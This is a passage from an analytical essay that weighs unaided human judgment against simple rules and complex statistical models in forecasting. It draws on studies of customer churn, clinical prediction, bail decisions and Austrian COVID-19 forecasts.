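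The adjustment improves on the rule only if E[*eu*] is more than half of E[*u*²], so it has to be related to the rule's upcoming error. If a forecaster in the example above adjusts recency's forecasts at random, with mean zero and variance 0.5, she raises her expected squared error in calm times from 1.33 to 1.83. If she learns of the jump in advance and adds 2 to the forecast for that period, she lowers her expected squared error for the period from 5.33 to 1.33. A computer would gain just as much if it received the same news in time.

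## Which of the best-known contests included a person?

We can tell whether people's adjustments to a rule help or hurt only if someone records people's predictions and scores them. Nobody did this in the flu comparison. Five other contests between simple rules and complex models are among those that writers cite most often in favour of the rules. For each, we need to know who chose the rule, who applied it, what it competed with, and whether anyone scored a person's unaided judgment.

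### What a fair test needs

A fair test has four contestants, all judging the same cases with the same information:

1. people using their unaided judgment
2. people who have instructions to follow the simple rule
3. a machine running the rule
4. a complex model

As before, *H* is the average error of unaided people, *R* that of the machine running the rule, and *C* that of the complex model. Let *F* be the average error of people following the rule. The gap between unaided people and the machine with the rule then has two parts:

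*H* − *R* = (*H* − *F*) + (*F* − *R*)

*F* − *R* measures slips in carrying out the rule, such as misreading a date. *H* − *F* measures what people lose by using their own judgment instead of the rule, and it is negative if they gain.

Suppose that unaided people get 24 percent of cases wrong, people following the rule 21 percent, the machine with the rule 20 percent, and the complex model 26 percent. A test of only unaided people and the complex model would look like a victory for human intelligence. All four results together show that people would do better to follow the rule than to use their own judgment. If unaided people had gotten only 18 percent wrong, they would have beaten both machines, and Gigerenzer's conclusion would hold for this task.

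The condition about equal information is easy to break, for instance if a sales manager has heard that a customer moved abroad and the machine has only the purchase dates. Since Gigerenzer's claim is about uncertainty, some cases should date from after conditions changed.

### Contests with rules that researchers built

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published the oldest of the five contests in 1999, in the book *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*. Collins's review of the book describes a competition on 20 data sets between take-the-best and several other methods, including multiple regression. The topics ranged from school dropout rates to the fertility of fish. For dropout rates, the most valid cue was a school's attendance rate. Collins reports in Behavioral Scientist that take-the-best matched or beat multiple regression, depending on the details of the test. Both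 competitors were formulas that the researchers applied to data, and no teacher or biologist judged the same pairs.

Woike, Hoffrage and Hertwig (2012), in *Estimating Quantities*, ran a larger contest on 99 data sets, where the task was to estimate a number instead of choosing between two options. One of their two heuristics, QEst, uses yes-or-no cues. For each cue, it averages the values of past cases in which the answer was no, and it starts with the cue that has the lowest average. Say that cities without an airport have 80,000 inhabitants on average and cities without a university have 150,000. For a city without an airport, QEst estimates 80,000 and stops. For a city with an airport but no university, it estimates 150,000. For a city with both, it uses the average of all past cities with both. The other heuristic, Zig-QEst, alternates between the lowest and the highest averages, so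 it deals with extreme cases at both ends first.

The competitors included a neural network, a regression tree and ordinary linear regression. Woike and colleagues trained every method on a random half or three quarters of each data set and tested it on the rest, repeating this 1,000 times. They scored accuracy on a scale where 0 means no better than always guessing the overall average and 1 means as accurate as the cues allow. Zig-QEst and the neural network tied for first place when the methods trained on half of the cases, and linear regression came first when they trained on three quarters. QEst predicted poorly in both conditions. Woike and colleagues fixed the main setting of the network and of the regression tree in advance, so those two methods might have done better with tuning.

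Software made all 1,386,000 sets of predictions. QEst is a variant of an older heuristic, QuickEst, whose designers made it round its estimates to imitate people, who tend to give round numbers. Woike and colleagues removed the rounding for the contest. They call Zig-QEst a plausible candidate for a model of how people estimate, but they would have needed people's estimates to test that idea.

Experts had some part in the contest about bank failures. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that David Aikman and his co-authors consulted a team of economists from the Bank of England before building a fast-and-frugal tree to identify banks at risk. The tree performed about as well as logistic regression, the usual tool, at predicting out-of-sample which banks failed in the 2008 financial crisis. In this account, the economists advised on the tree, but nobody asked them to predict which banks would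 fail. Such a test would have been hard to run fairly after 2008, because the economists already knew a good deal about which banks had failed and why.

### The nine-month rule

Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim's 2008 study of the hiatus rule, *Instant Customer Base Analysis: Managerial Heuristics Often "Get It Right"*, comes closest to a human win because the rule came from managers.

A shop whose customers have no contract never learns for certain that one of them has left. It sees only that she has stopped buying, perhaps for good and perhaps for a few months. The complex model in the study, known as Pareto/NBD, assumes that each customer buys at random moments at her own average rate, *λ*, until she drops out at a moment that the shop can't observe. If her dropout rate is *μ* and she has bought nothing for a time *s*, the probability that she is still a customer is

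*P* = 1 / (1 + *μ*(exp((*λ* + *μ*)*s*) − 1) / (*λ* + *μ*))

Take two customers with a dropout rate of 0.03 a month. Anna buys every two months on average (*λ* = 0.5) and has bought nothing for eight months. Ben buys every ten months (*λ* = 0.1) and has bought nothing for ten. The formula gives Anna a 21 percent chance of still being a customer and Ben a 62 percent chance. The nine-month rule instead classifies Anna as active, because eight months is below the limit, and Ben as inactive, because ten is above it.

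The model looks more sensible here, but in practice nobody knows a customer's *λ* and *μ*. The model has to estimate from past purchases how these rates vary among customers, and the estimates depend on the sample. In *The bias bias*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) use this dependence to explain the study's results. They expect the rule to have high bias, because it treats Anna and Ben alike, but low variance, because its only number is the length of the hiatus.

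Wübben and von Wangenheim fitted the model to 40 weeks of purchases by at least 2,330 customers at each of three firms, then tested both methods on the next 40 weeks. According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, the rule misclassified 23 percent of the airline's customers and the model 27 percent. For the clothing firm the error rates were 17 and 25 percent, and for an online CD retailer they were equal. Brighton and Gigerenzer report the same results as accuracies, but their figure of 74 percent for the model on the airline data implies an error of 26 percent, which doesn't change the ranking. The complex models did better at only one task, forecasting the total purchases of the whole customer base.

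All the descriptions suggest that the managers did not also make forecasts. Katsikopoulos and colleagues write that managers at the airline and the clothing firm reported the value of nine months. Brighton and Gigerenzer write that experienced managers recommended the cut-offs. In a set of lecture slides, *Quantitative Service Research*, von Wangenheim (2007) recounts the conversation with a retailer that led to the study. The retailer said the firm relied on its customer database and past experience. It classed customers as inactive after nine months without a purchase and then tried to win them back. To find its best future customers, it took the top 10 percent of past customers. The retailer saw no reason to use a prediction model and disliked the idea of "implementing something we don't even really understand". Von Wangenheim's research question was how much better complex models are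 than the simple heuristics that managers commonly apply.

So the managers supplied the rule and its threshold, and the researchers applied it to the purchase records. None of these accounts mentions a manager predicting from a customer's history whether that customer would buy again. The retailer's everyday practice was also mechanical prediction, because every customer who went nine months without buying got the same new status. A manager who looked at Anna's history might well have noticed that eight months is a long gap for someone who usually buys every two months. The manager might also have kept a favourite customer on the active list for too long. The study has no data on how often managers would have made such exceptions or whether the exceptions would have reduced the errors.

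Later work on this question also leaves managers out. In his book *Analytical CRM*, Wübben repeats that the Pareto/NBD model and a closely related model do not outperform simple management heuristics, and then tries another machine-learning method, support vector machines. The conference paper *Instant Customer Base Analysis* (2017) suggests that the standard models may do badly because they ignore influences such as direct marketing. It compares the heuristics with the standard model and with a version that includes such influences. *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts* extends the comparison to four kinds of forecast, including when a customer will buy next, and reports that the model-based forecasts outperform the heuristics. There is therefore some dispute about whether the nine-month rule beats complex models.

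### Sixty data sets

In *Recency* (2018), Artinger, Kozodoi and colleagues, including von Wangenheim and Gigerenzer, tested the hiatus rule on 60 data sets, 24 from retail and the others from areas such as medicine, weather, sport, banking and crime. The task in each was to predict whether a past event would happen again, such as a patient's return to hospital. The rule competed against random forests (a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees), logistic regression, and two models of the Pareto/NBD type. Every method learned from the first half of the period and made predictions for the second.

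The measure of success was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct predictions among cases where the event recurred and the share among cases where it didn't. If only 10 percent of customers buy again, a method that predicts no one will is right 90 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50 percent. The hiatus rule had the highest average balanced accuracy, and its lead over every complex method was statistically significant. But it was the best method in only 60 percent of the data sets. For example, the time since a country's last win was of little use in predicting the winner of the Eurovision Song Contest, and the order of performances mattered much more.

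The set-up may have favoured the rule, because the complex methods predicted a recurrence only when they gave it a probability of at least 50 percent. That cut-off is sensible for maximising plain accuracy, but a lower one gives better balanced accuracy when recurrences are rare. Artinger and colleagues say they repeated the analysis with optimal cut-offs and got qualitatively the same results.

They introduce the study as addressing when to use "computerized methods or rely on human judgement", and return to this choice in their discussion. But they collected no judgments from people. A computer calculated the predictions of both the hiatus rule and the random forest, so "human judgement" here means the hiatus rule.

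### Who competed with whom

| Contest | Who chose the rule | Who applied it | What it competed with | Did anyone score unaided judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czerlinski and colleagues, 20 data sets | The researchers | The researchers, by calculation | Multiple regression | No |
| Wübben and von Wangenheim, three firms | Managers, who also gave the threshold | The researchers, on purchase records | Pareto/NBD and a related model | No sign of it in any account |
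| Artinger and colleagues, 60 data sets | Marketers chose the form, researchers the threshold | A computer | Random forest, logistic regression, two purchase models | No |
| Aikman and colleagues, bank failures | The researchers, with advice from Bank of England economists | The researchers, on bank data | Logistic regression | No sign of it in the account by Katsikopoulos and colleagues |
| Woike and colleagues, 99 data sets | The researchers | A computer | Neural network, regression tree, linear regression and others | No |

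All five studies compared the same pair out of the six possible among the four contestants: the mechanically applied rule (*R*) and the complex model (*C*). None included a person (*H*), so none can support the step from "simple rules beat complex models" to "people beat complex models".

Researchers may leave people out partly because testing them takes so long. Suppose a manager misjudges 23 percent of customers and a model misjudges 26 percent, roughly the gap in the airline data. If each judged a separate random sample, each would need about 1,600 customers before the difference reached two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. At half a minute per customer, that would take the manager more than 13 hours. Having both judge the same customers would usually reduce the number needed, but a computer can repeat the whole exercise a thousand times overnight. Most of these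 researchers also wanted to find out when a simple formula predicts better than a complex one, and they didn't need a manager's opinion for that.

### How much credit do the managers deserve?

One argument for the human side is that marketers devised the hiatus rule themselves. Artinger and colleagues trace it to the 1910s, when catalogue companies stopped sending mail to customers who had bought nothing for 12 months. Those marketers picked one cue among many, recency of purchase, and a century later it turned out to be the most informative variable in 42 of the 60 data sets. The retailer who told von Wangenheim that the firm's simple rules worked well was also right to doubt that a complex model would do better. On this view, a good rule preserves human judgment, so managers deserve part of the credit when it beats a complex model.

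This is a reasonable point about where the rule came from, since managers learned something true about customers and put it into a form that anyone can use. It is weaker as evidence of how well managers judge. Researchers noticed this rule because it was widely used, and nobody has counted the rules of thumb that firms tried and dropped, or those they still use that predict badly. The firms' own experience may also have made the rule look more accurate than it was. If a catalogue company stops writing to customers after a year without a purchase, those customers have less reason to come back, and the company will conclude that it was right to drop them.

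The threshold is even weaker evidence of the managers' skill. In the main analysis of the 60 data sets, Artinger and colleagues didn't ask practitioners for a threshold but set it at half the length of the training period, whether the data were about shoppers or tornadoes. The rule still had the highest average accuracy. Knowing that recent purchases matter evidently helped a lot, but the managers' figure of nine months may have added little. *R*, the error of a machine running the rule, already reflects both the idea and the number. To show that managers add anything beyond them, someone would have to give the managers the customer records and score their answers.

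## When people and simple rules judge the same cases, who does better?

Psychologists have compared people with formulas on the same cases since the 1950s. The contests about customers and banks did not include this comparison. Most of the research covers fairly stable fields such as medicine, hiring and the courts, where old cases are a good guide to new ones. In these fields people rarely do better than a simple rule, and quite often do worse.

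### Clinicians against formulas

Meehl and his successors call unaided judgment "clinical prediction". An example is a psychologist's impression that a client may be suicidal (Aegisdottir, 2006). By 1965, about ten years after his book came out, Meehl knew of only one study in which clinicians had beaten the statistical method, and the psychologist Lewis Goldberg disputed even that one.

William Grove and his colleagues later reviewed 136 such studies of health and behaviour. Collins reports in Behavioral Scientist that the mechanical method did better in 63 of them, the human experts did better in 8, and the two tied in 65. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the average advantage of the mechanical methods at about 10 percent.

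Clinicians and mechanical methods tied in nearly half of the studies, so the review doesn't show that clinicians are bad at prediction. It does bear on the premise missing from Gigerenzer's argument, that people do at least as well as a machine running a simple rule (*H* ≤ *R*). If we treat all the mechanical methods as simple rules, which is roughly right for the older studies, the premise held in 73 of the 136 studies and failed in 63. People beat the rule in only 8 studies.

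### Equal weights and random weights

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes called a linear model "proper" if its weights were chosen to fit past outcomes as closely as possible. He showed that "improper" models, whose weights are set in other ways, such as by intuition, at random, or by making them all equal, could still beat clinicians.

One of his examples comes from his own department at the University of Oregon, where the faculty rated 111 graduate students some years after admission. The applications provided three cues: a test score, undergraduate grades, and how selective the student's college had been. When a regression on these cues was tested on students it hadn't been fitted to, its predictions correlated at 0.38 with the faculty's ratings. Putting the cues on a common scale and adding them up gave 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings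 correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings, but that figure is very rough because it covers only 23 students.

Simple addition does well because the errors in different cues partly cancel. If *m* cues each correlate at *r* with the outcome and at *ρ* with one another, their sum correlates with the outcome at

*mr* / √(*m* + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Three weak cues that each correlate with the outcome at *r* = 0.3, and with each other at *ρ* = 0.2, correlate with the outcome at 0.44 when added together with equal weights. The exact weights matter less than one might expect. If *X* and *Y* are unrelated cues with the same spread, the scores *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still correlate at 0.80.

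Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan had compared several kinds of weights with human judges on five tasks. The table shows how well each correlated with the truth.

| Task | Human judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
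| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Invented values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | none given |

They drew 10,000 sets of random weights per task and fixed only the signs, so that each cue moved the prediction in the right direction. The average random formula still matched or beat the average judge on all five tasks. Regression beat equal weights only on the psychiatric cases, which had 861 patients for 11 test scores, compared with 90 students for 10 cues in the grades task. According to Dawes, regression can need as many as 15 or 20 cases per cue before it predicts new cases better than equal weights do. The same trade-off between bias and variance helps take-the-best in small samples.

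### Experts against models of themselves

The "models of the judges" in the table are equations like those Kahneman described. A researcher fits each equation to one person's judgments without using the true outcomes, so all its information about the task comes from the person it replaces. Psychologists call this method bootstrapping, but it is unrelated to the statistical technique of the same name.

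In 1970, Goldberg tried this with 29 clinical psychologists who were using personality test scores to tell neurotic patients from psychotic ones. For 26 of the 29, the model of the psychologist predicted better than the psychologist did. In the Illinois study, the model did better than the judge for all 80 judges.

Dawes knew of one published exception. Robert Libby gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. The officers got 74 percent right on average, and models of their judgments got 72 percent. However, several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled those ratios before fitting the models, 72 percent of the models beat the officers they were modeled on.

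Dawes adds in a footnote that linear models fitted to the outcomes reached about 78 percent on the same kind of task. A single cue, the ratio of assets to liabilities, classified 80 percent of Libby's firms correctly, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better than that. This would put the simple rule first, the fitted model second and the people last. But Dawes doesn't say how he picked the ratio or what cutoff he used, and a rule chosen after the outcomes are known has an unfair advantage.

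### The lens model equation

The usual explanation for why a model of a person's judgments can predict the outcome better than the person does starts from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which the person sees the outcome only through the cues, as if through a lens. A researcher fits two regressions on the same cues, one to predict the outcome and one to predict the person's judgments. Four correlations then describe how the outcome, the judgments and the two sets of predictions are related.

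- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the outcome and the first regression's predictions. It measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the judgments and the second regression's predictions. It measures how closely the person sticks to one set of weights.
- *G* is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and measures how well the person's weights match the right ones.
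- *C* is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the person knows something about the outcome that a weighted sum of these cues misses.

The person's accuracy *r*ₐ, the correlation between judgments and outcomes, is then

*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

This is an algebraic identity, so it holds whatever theory of the mind is true. Each regression splits its target into a predicted part and a remainder that doesn't correlate with any of the cues. Any agreement between judgments and outcomes must therefore come from their predicted parts, their remainders, or both.

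Replacing a judge with a regression model of her judgments sets *R*ₛ to 1 and removes the second term, so the model's accuracy is *G* · *R*ₑ. If a judge has *G* = 0.9, *R*ₑ = 0.7, *R*ₛ = 0.75 and *C* = 0, her accuracy is 0.47 and her model's is 0.63, even though the model uses no information that she lacks.

If *C* is positive, the model also loses something, because it discards whatever she knows beyond the weighted sum. Rearranging the equation shows that she beats her model only if

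*C* > *G* · *R*ₑ · √((1 − *R*ₛ)/(1 + *R*ₛ)) / √(1 − *R*ₑ²)

For this judge the right-hand side is 0.33. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these quantities from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. (The published version, from 2008, covers 249 tasks.) The averages were 0.05 for *C*, 0.81 for *G*, 0.79 for *R*ₑ and 0.80 for *R*ₛ. A judge with exactly these values of *G*, *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ would need a *C* of about 0.35 to beat her model. People's average accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.64 for the models of them.

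Experts come closer to matching the model of the judge. In the tasks with expert judges, *C* averaged 0.17, and with the experts' other averages (0.68, 0.74 and 0.83) the break-even value is about 0.23. Averages taken across different tasks don't describe any real expert, but they suggest that experts know a fair amount that a weighted sum leaves out, though not quite enough to match the model. The model did better on average in every category of task that Karelaia and Hogarth examined. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, corrected such studies for sampling error and other sources of error, and the models' success increased.

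Researchers usually call *R*ₛ consistency, but it measures consistency only if the person is trying to add up the cues. Suppose a doctor follows Green and Mehr's coronary-care tree without error, in a hospital where the answers to its three questions are unrelated and each is yes half the time. A regression on the three answers can't reproduce the tree exactly, so her *R*ₛ would be 0.86, and she would look somewhat erratic despite being perfectly consistent.

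Showing people the same case twice avoids this problem. Besides the radiologists who contradicted themselves, Collins mentions software professionals whose two estimates of the effort for the same task correlated at 0.7. If each estimate is a stable opinion plus new random noise, a single estimate correlates with the stable opinion at √0.7, or about 0.84. The noise then makes their estimates about 16 percent less accurate than their stable opinions would be. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the average person is about 14 percent less accurate than her model (0.55 against 0.64), so this much noise would be enough to explain the gap.

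### What if the weights are nonsense?

In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) tried to separate the benefit of good weights from the benefit of consistent ones. They used records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates and training in this kind of assessment had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then overall. Yu and Kuncel checked how well the overall rating predicted supervisors' later ratings of the candidates' performance.

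They then replaced the overall rating with weighted sums of the seven dimension ratings, using random positive weights. In one version they applied the same set of weights to every candidate, and in the other they drew new weights for each candidate. They repeated both versions 10,000 times.

| Correlation with later performance | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
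| Expert's overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same random weights for everyone (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

All 10,000 fixed sets of random weights beat the experts at company B, and 77 percent of them did at company A. The experts did better than weights that changed from candidate to candidate, though not by much at company B. Puzzlingly, in the first sample from company B, the changing weights had the same average as the experts but reportedly beat them in only 8 percent of the runs, where one would expect about half.

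The best-fitting weights have an unfair advantage because Yu and Kuncel fitted and scored them on the same candidates. The random and equal weights don't have this advantage, but they still depend on people, because the psychologists rated the candidates on the seven dimensions. The study therefore shows that experts lose accuracy when they combine their own ratings into a verdict, but not that a machine could have done without the experts.

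### People, simple rules and complex models together

Few studies have scored a person, a simple rule and a complex model on the same problem. One of the earliest, published by Green and Mehr in 1997, is the study behind the coronary-care tree. Doctors at the Michigan hospital had been sending about 90 percent of patients with suspected heart attacks to the coronary care unit. Green and Mehr compared the doctors' decisions with those of the tree and an existing logistic regression instrument. The tree sent more of the patients who were having heart attacks to the unit than the doctors did, and fewer of the patients who weren't. It also compared well with the regression.

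A doctor who sends nearly everyone to coronary care may be afraid of missing a heart attack and being sued, so we can't tell from her decision exactly what she would have predicted. But that fear can't explain why the doctors missed more heart attacks than the tree did.

The bail study that Gigerenzer cites, *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017), is much larger. It covers 165,000 cases of people charged with nonviolent offences in a large American city. Judges had to decide whether to release each defendant without bail until the trial. They released 69 percent this way, and 13 percent of all defendants later failed to appear in court.

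Under the two-cue rule, defendants get 8 points if they are 18 to 20 years old, 6 if they are 21 to 25, 4 if they are 26 to 30, 2 if they are 31 to 50, and none if they are older. One earlier failure to appear in court adds 6 points, two add 8, three add 9, and four or more add 10. Defendants with fewer than 10.5 points are released. A 23-year-old who has missed court once has 12 points and has to post bail, while a 40-year-old with the same record has 8 and is released.

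Jung and colleagues estimate that this rule, which matched a 64-feature random forest, would release 84 percent of defendants. About half as many people would have to post bail as under the judges, and 13.6 percent would fail to appear, compared with 13.3 percent under the judges. For nearly all of the 23 judges with at least 1,000 cases, a version of the rule with a different cut-off would have released more people and led to fewer missed court dates.

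These are estimates because nobody can observe what a defendant would have done if the judge had decided differently. Jung and colleagues used the actual outcome where the rule and the judge agreed, and a statistical model's prediction where they disagreed. This could make the rule look better than it is if judges detain people for good reasons that aren't in the records, such as an evasive manner in court. To test this, Jung and colleagues assumed a hidden trait that doubles a defendant's odds of release and also doubles or halves the odds of missing court. This typically changed the estimates by only half a percentage point. With tripled odds, the estimates changed by about one point. Information known only to the judges would need to have quite a strong effect to reverse the result.

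The judges also appear to have been inconsistent. Some released more than 90 percent of defendants and others only about half, though their defendants were similar. Young defendants who had missed court four or more times were released about as often as older ones who had missed court once. Part of the rule's advantage therefore comes from applying the same standard to every defendant, whichever judge hears the case, which even a consistent judge couldn't achieve alone.

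To show that the result isn't special to bail, Jung and colleagues built similar rules for 22 other data sets, without human competitors. Rules with at most five cues had an average score of 0.87 on a measure known as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random forests scored 0.92. Jung and colleagues explain why simplifying costs so little by treating it as random error in the scores of a better model. If *A* is the better model's AUC, Φ the cumulative normal distribution, and *γ* the variance of the added error divided by the variance of the scores within each group, the AUC falls to

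Φ(Φ⁻¹(*A*) / √(1 + *γ*))

With *A* = 0.92 and *γ* = 0.5, this is 0.87. The same arithmetic applies to a person who follows a rule but occasionally slips. Small slips reduce her accuracy only a little, so if people do clearly worse than a simple rule, they are probably not following it closely.

Dressel and Farid's (2018) study of reoffending, *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, seemed more favourable to people. Participants recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants from Florida and predicted who would be arrested again within two years. They were right 62 percent of the time on average, and a majority vote of 20 people was right 67 percent of the time. COMPAS, a commercial program that courts use and that can draw on 137 pieces of information, was right 65 percent of the time. A linear model with two cues, age and number of previous convictions,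 was right about 67 percent of the time. The two-cue model thus matched COMPAS and beat the average individual, although the study was usually reported as showing that amateurs can match the courts' software.

Lin and colleagues (2020), including two researchers from the bail study, repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result. But participants in the original experiment learned after each answer whether they had been right, and judges rarely get such feedback. Without it, participants fell further behind the algorithms. The algorithms also did better than people when both had more information about each defendant, which suggests that people had trouble using the extra information.

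### Do people stick to simple rules?

Gigerenzer's second premise was that people handle uncertainty by using simple rules. They follow some of these rules quite reliably. Under the recognition heuristic, a person who has heard of only one of two options picks that one. According to Collins, amateur players and laypeople predicting Wimbledon matches followed it in about 90 percent of the cases where it applied, as did people judging which of two cities was larger.

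The evidence on take-the-best is more mixed, with some people following the rule and others not. In *Empirical tests of a fast-and-frugal heuristic*, Newell, Weston and Shanks (2003) had people choose between the shares of two companies and buy cues about them one at a time. Take-the-best stops at the first cue that separates the options, but many participants kept buying after they had found one. Bröder (2000) reported that people act more like take-the-best when each cue costs them money.

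The lens model studies are consistent with this. Karelaia and Hogarth compared tasks by how the cues relate to the truth. People's average accuracy was lowest, at 0.51, in tasks with noncompensatory weights, the pattern that suits take-the-best. It was highest, at 0.66, where all cues deserved equal weight. If take-the-best came naturally to people, they should have done well in the noncompensatory tasks. Their average *R*ₛ was also lowest in those tasks (0.74, against 0.82 elsewhere). As the example of the doctor shows, a low *R*ₛ might come from a rule that isn't a weighted sum, but the low accuracy is harder to reconcile with people using take-the-best.

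People may still use heuristics, but this evidence makes it risky to assume that they are as accurate as the heuristics themselves. The accuracy figures come from a computer that follows the rule exactly, while a person might check an extra cue out of curiosity.

### Were the contests fair to people?

Defenders of human judgment have good reasons to distrust some of these comparisons. In *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making to Investigate Human-ML Complementarity*, Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022) complain that some experiments give untrained online workers tasks that require expertise. Others hide information that people would normally have. For example, a doctor can see how ill a patient looks and a judge talks to the defendant, but the recorded data don't include those impressions.

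The complaint about training applies to Dressel and Farid's participants but not to Goldberg's clinicians, the hiring psychologists or the bail judges, who were all doing something close to their ordinary jobs. Karelaia and Hogarth did not find that experts were more accurate than novices after allowing for differences between the tasks, though the experts were more consistent. When a university vice-president made the same objection to Dawes, saying the studies had merely used poor judges, Dawes replied that nobody had produced better ones. Of Goldberg's 29 clinicians, 5 did better than equal weights and none did better than a properly fitted formula.

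The complaint about withheld information is more serious, and some of the data support it. In tasks with more than three cues, Karelaia and Hogarth found that people's average accuracy was 0.46 when researchers gave them the cue values and 0.62 when they had to find or work out the values themselves. Across all tasks, *C* was also larger when people found their own cues (0.13 against 0.03), so they were probably using information that the researchers hadn't recorded. A contest in which people see only a typed list of numbers can therefore make them look less accurate than they are at work.

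The models of the judges still did better than the judges in these tasks, though by a smaller margin. The hiring psychologists may also have had information that the formula lacked, for instance from meeting the candidates and reading their résumés, yet they did worse. Dawes limits his claim to cases where the person and the formula have the same cues, in a form that can be coded. He knew of no study of such cases in which clinical judgment had done better.

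Rastogi and colleagues also point out that people may have goals other than the one the researchers score. A banker deciding on a loan might want to keep a good relationship with a client as well as avoid a default. In many American courts, a judge may consider whether a defendant is dangerous, which a rule that predicts only missed court dates leaves out. But in the jurisdiction that Jung and colleagues studied, the law didn't allow judges to consider danger to the public in these decisions, so the comparison is fairer than it would be elsewhere.

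Dawes also often heard the objection that people might do better at predicting the distant future. He replied that people start out less accurate than formulas, so they could do better later only if formulas lost accuracy faster, and nobody had given him a reason to expect that. A sudden change in conditions might be such a reason, because a person may hear about it before anyone refits the formula.

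## Do people do better than simple rules when conditions are changing?

Someone who hears on Monday that the government is closing schools can lower her forecast of infections the same day, before the closure affects any figures. If people use such news well, they could match or beat a machine running a simple rule (*H* ≤ *R*) when conditions change. Several research groups have scored forecasts made in volatile times, and papers that Gigerenzer co-wrote cite two of these comparisons.

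### Economists and interest rates

In the flu paper, Katsikopoulos and colleagues summarise a finding from William Sherden's 1998 book *The Fortune Sellers*. Economists forecast highly stable variables, such as government spending, more accurately than simple heuristics did, but the heuristics were more accurate for highly volatile variables, such as interest rates. The two were about equally accurate for variables of intermediate volatility, such as real GNP growth. The summary doesn't include error rates, so the size of these differences is unclear.

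Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite this finding in support of their unstable-world principle, which it does support if economists' forecasts count as a complex method. If the forecasts count as human judgment instead, the finding counts against the version of the principle in Gigerenzer's book, because people won when conditions were stable and lost when they were unstable.

A little arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the simple rule is to repeat today's interest rate. Let *s*ₑ be the typical size (standard deviation) of the coming changes and *s*ᵤ that of an economist's departures from today's rate, with both averaging zero. The condition for a useful adjustment to a rule then becomes a condition on the correlation *r* between the two:

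*r* > *s*ᵤ / (2*s*ₑ)

If rates typically change by 0.5 points over the forecast period and a forecaster typically departs from today's rate by 0.4, her departures have to correlate with the changes at more than 0.4 to beat a forecast of no change. If she departs by only 0.1, a correlation above 0.1 is enough. Forecasts far from today's rate therefore need a lot of foresight, which is hard to have if markets have already reacted to the public news. Government spending is easier to foresee because an economist can read next year's budget.

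This finding is limited evidence about human judgment. Many economists forecast with statistical models, so they may not rely on unaided judgment. Interest rates also jump around in years when nothing unusual happens, so volatility in a variable doesn't necessarily mean that conditions have changed.

### The Austrian COVID-19 team

The other comparison comes from Katsikopoulos and colleagues' reply to Castle and the other commentators. They report that a simple trend rule beat the experts who forecast COVID-19 cases for the Austrian government. The rule used the largest trend over any two days in the most recent week. Their source is a May 2021 article by R. Schweiger in the magazine *Profil*, and they give no numbers.

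Detailed figures for a similar rule are less favourable. A member of the Austrian parliament, Loacker, asked the health minister what use the team's expensive forecasts were when a linear trend calculated in Excel had been more accurate in 9 of 12 cases. The minister, Mückstein (2021), replied with a list of 33 national forecasts made between October 2020 and May 2021. Each predicted new infections per 100,000 inhabitants over seven days, nearly always for the week ending eight days later. To make the comparison fairer, the team recalculated the Excel trend using only the data available on the day of each forecast. The averages below come from the percentage errors in that list.

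| Forecasts made | Number | Trend rule closer | Team's average error | Trend rule's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 28 to January 12 | 14 | 3 | 11.2% | 17.7% |
| January 19 to February 19 | 6 | 2 | 15.2% | 18.8% |
| February 23 to May 4 | 11 | 10 | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| May 11 and 18 | 2 | 0 | 4.8% | 27.7% |
| All | 33 | 15 | 13.8% | 16.1% |

The rule's good record comes almost entirely from one spring. Mückstein objects that the critics chose their method after the fact, to suit a wave in which national cases happened to rise and fall in nearly straight lines. The critics also left out three forecasts from their period, but the rule was closer in two of them, so including all three would have given it 11 wins out of 15.

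The forecasts at the turning points are more informative. On November 17, just after the peak of the autumn wave, the trend rule predicted 553 infections, the team predicted 374, and the true figure was 409. On March 23, near the peak of the spring wave, the rule predicted 285, the team predicted 328, and the true figure was 245. The team was much closer than the rule at the first turning point but further off at the second. Another simple rule, repeating the latest weekly figure, would have been almost perfect in the last week of March, when the figure went from 247 to 245, but badly wrong in early May, when it fell from 124 to 84 within a week.

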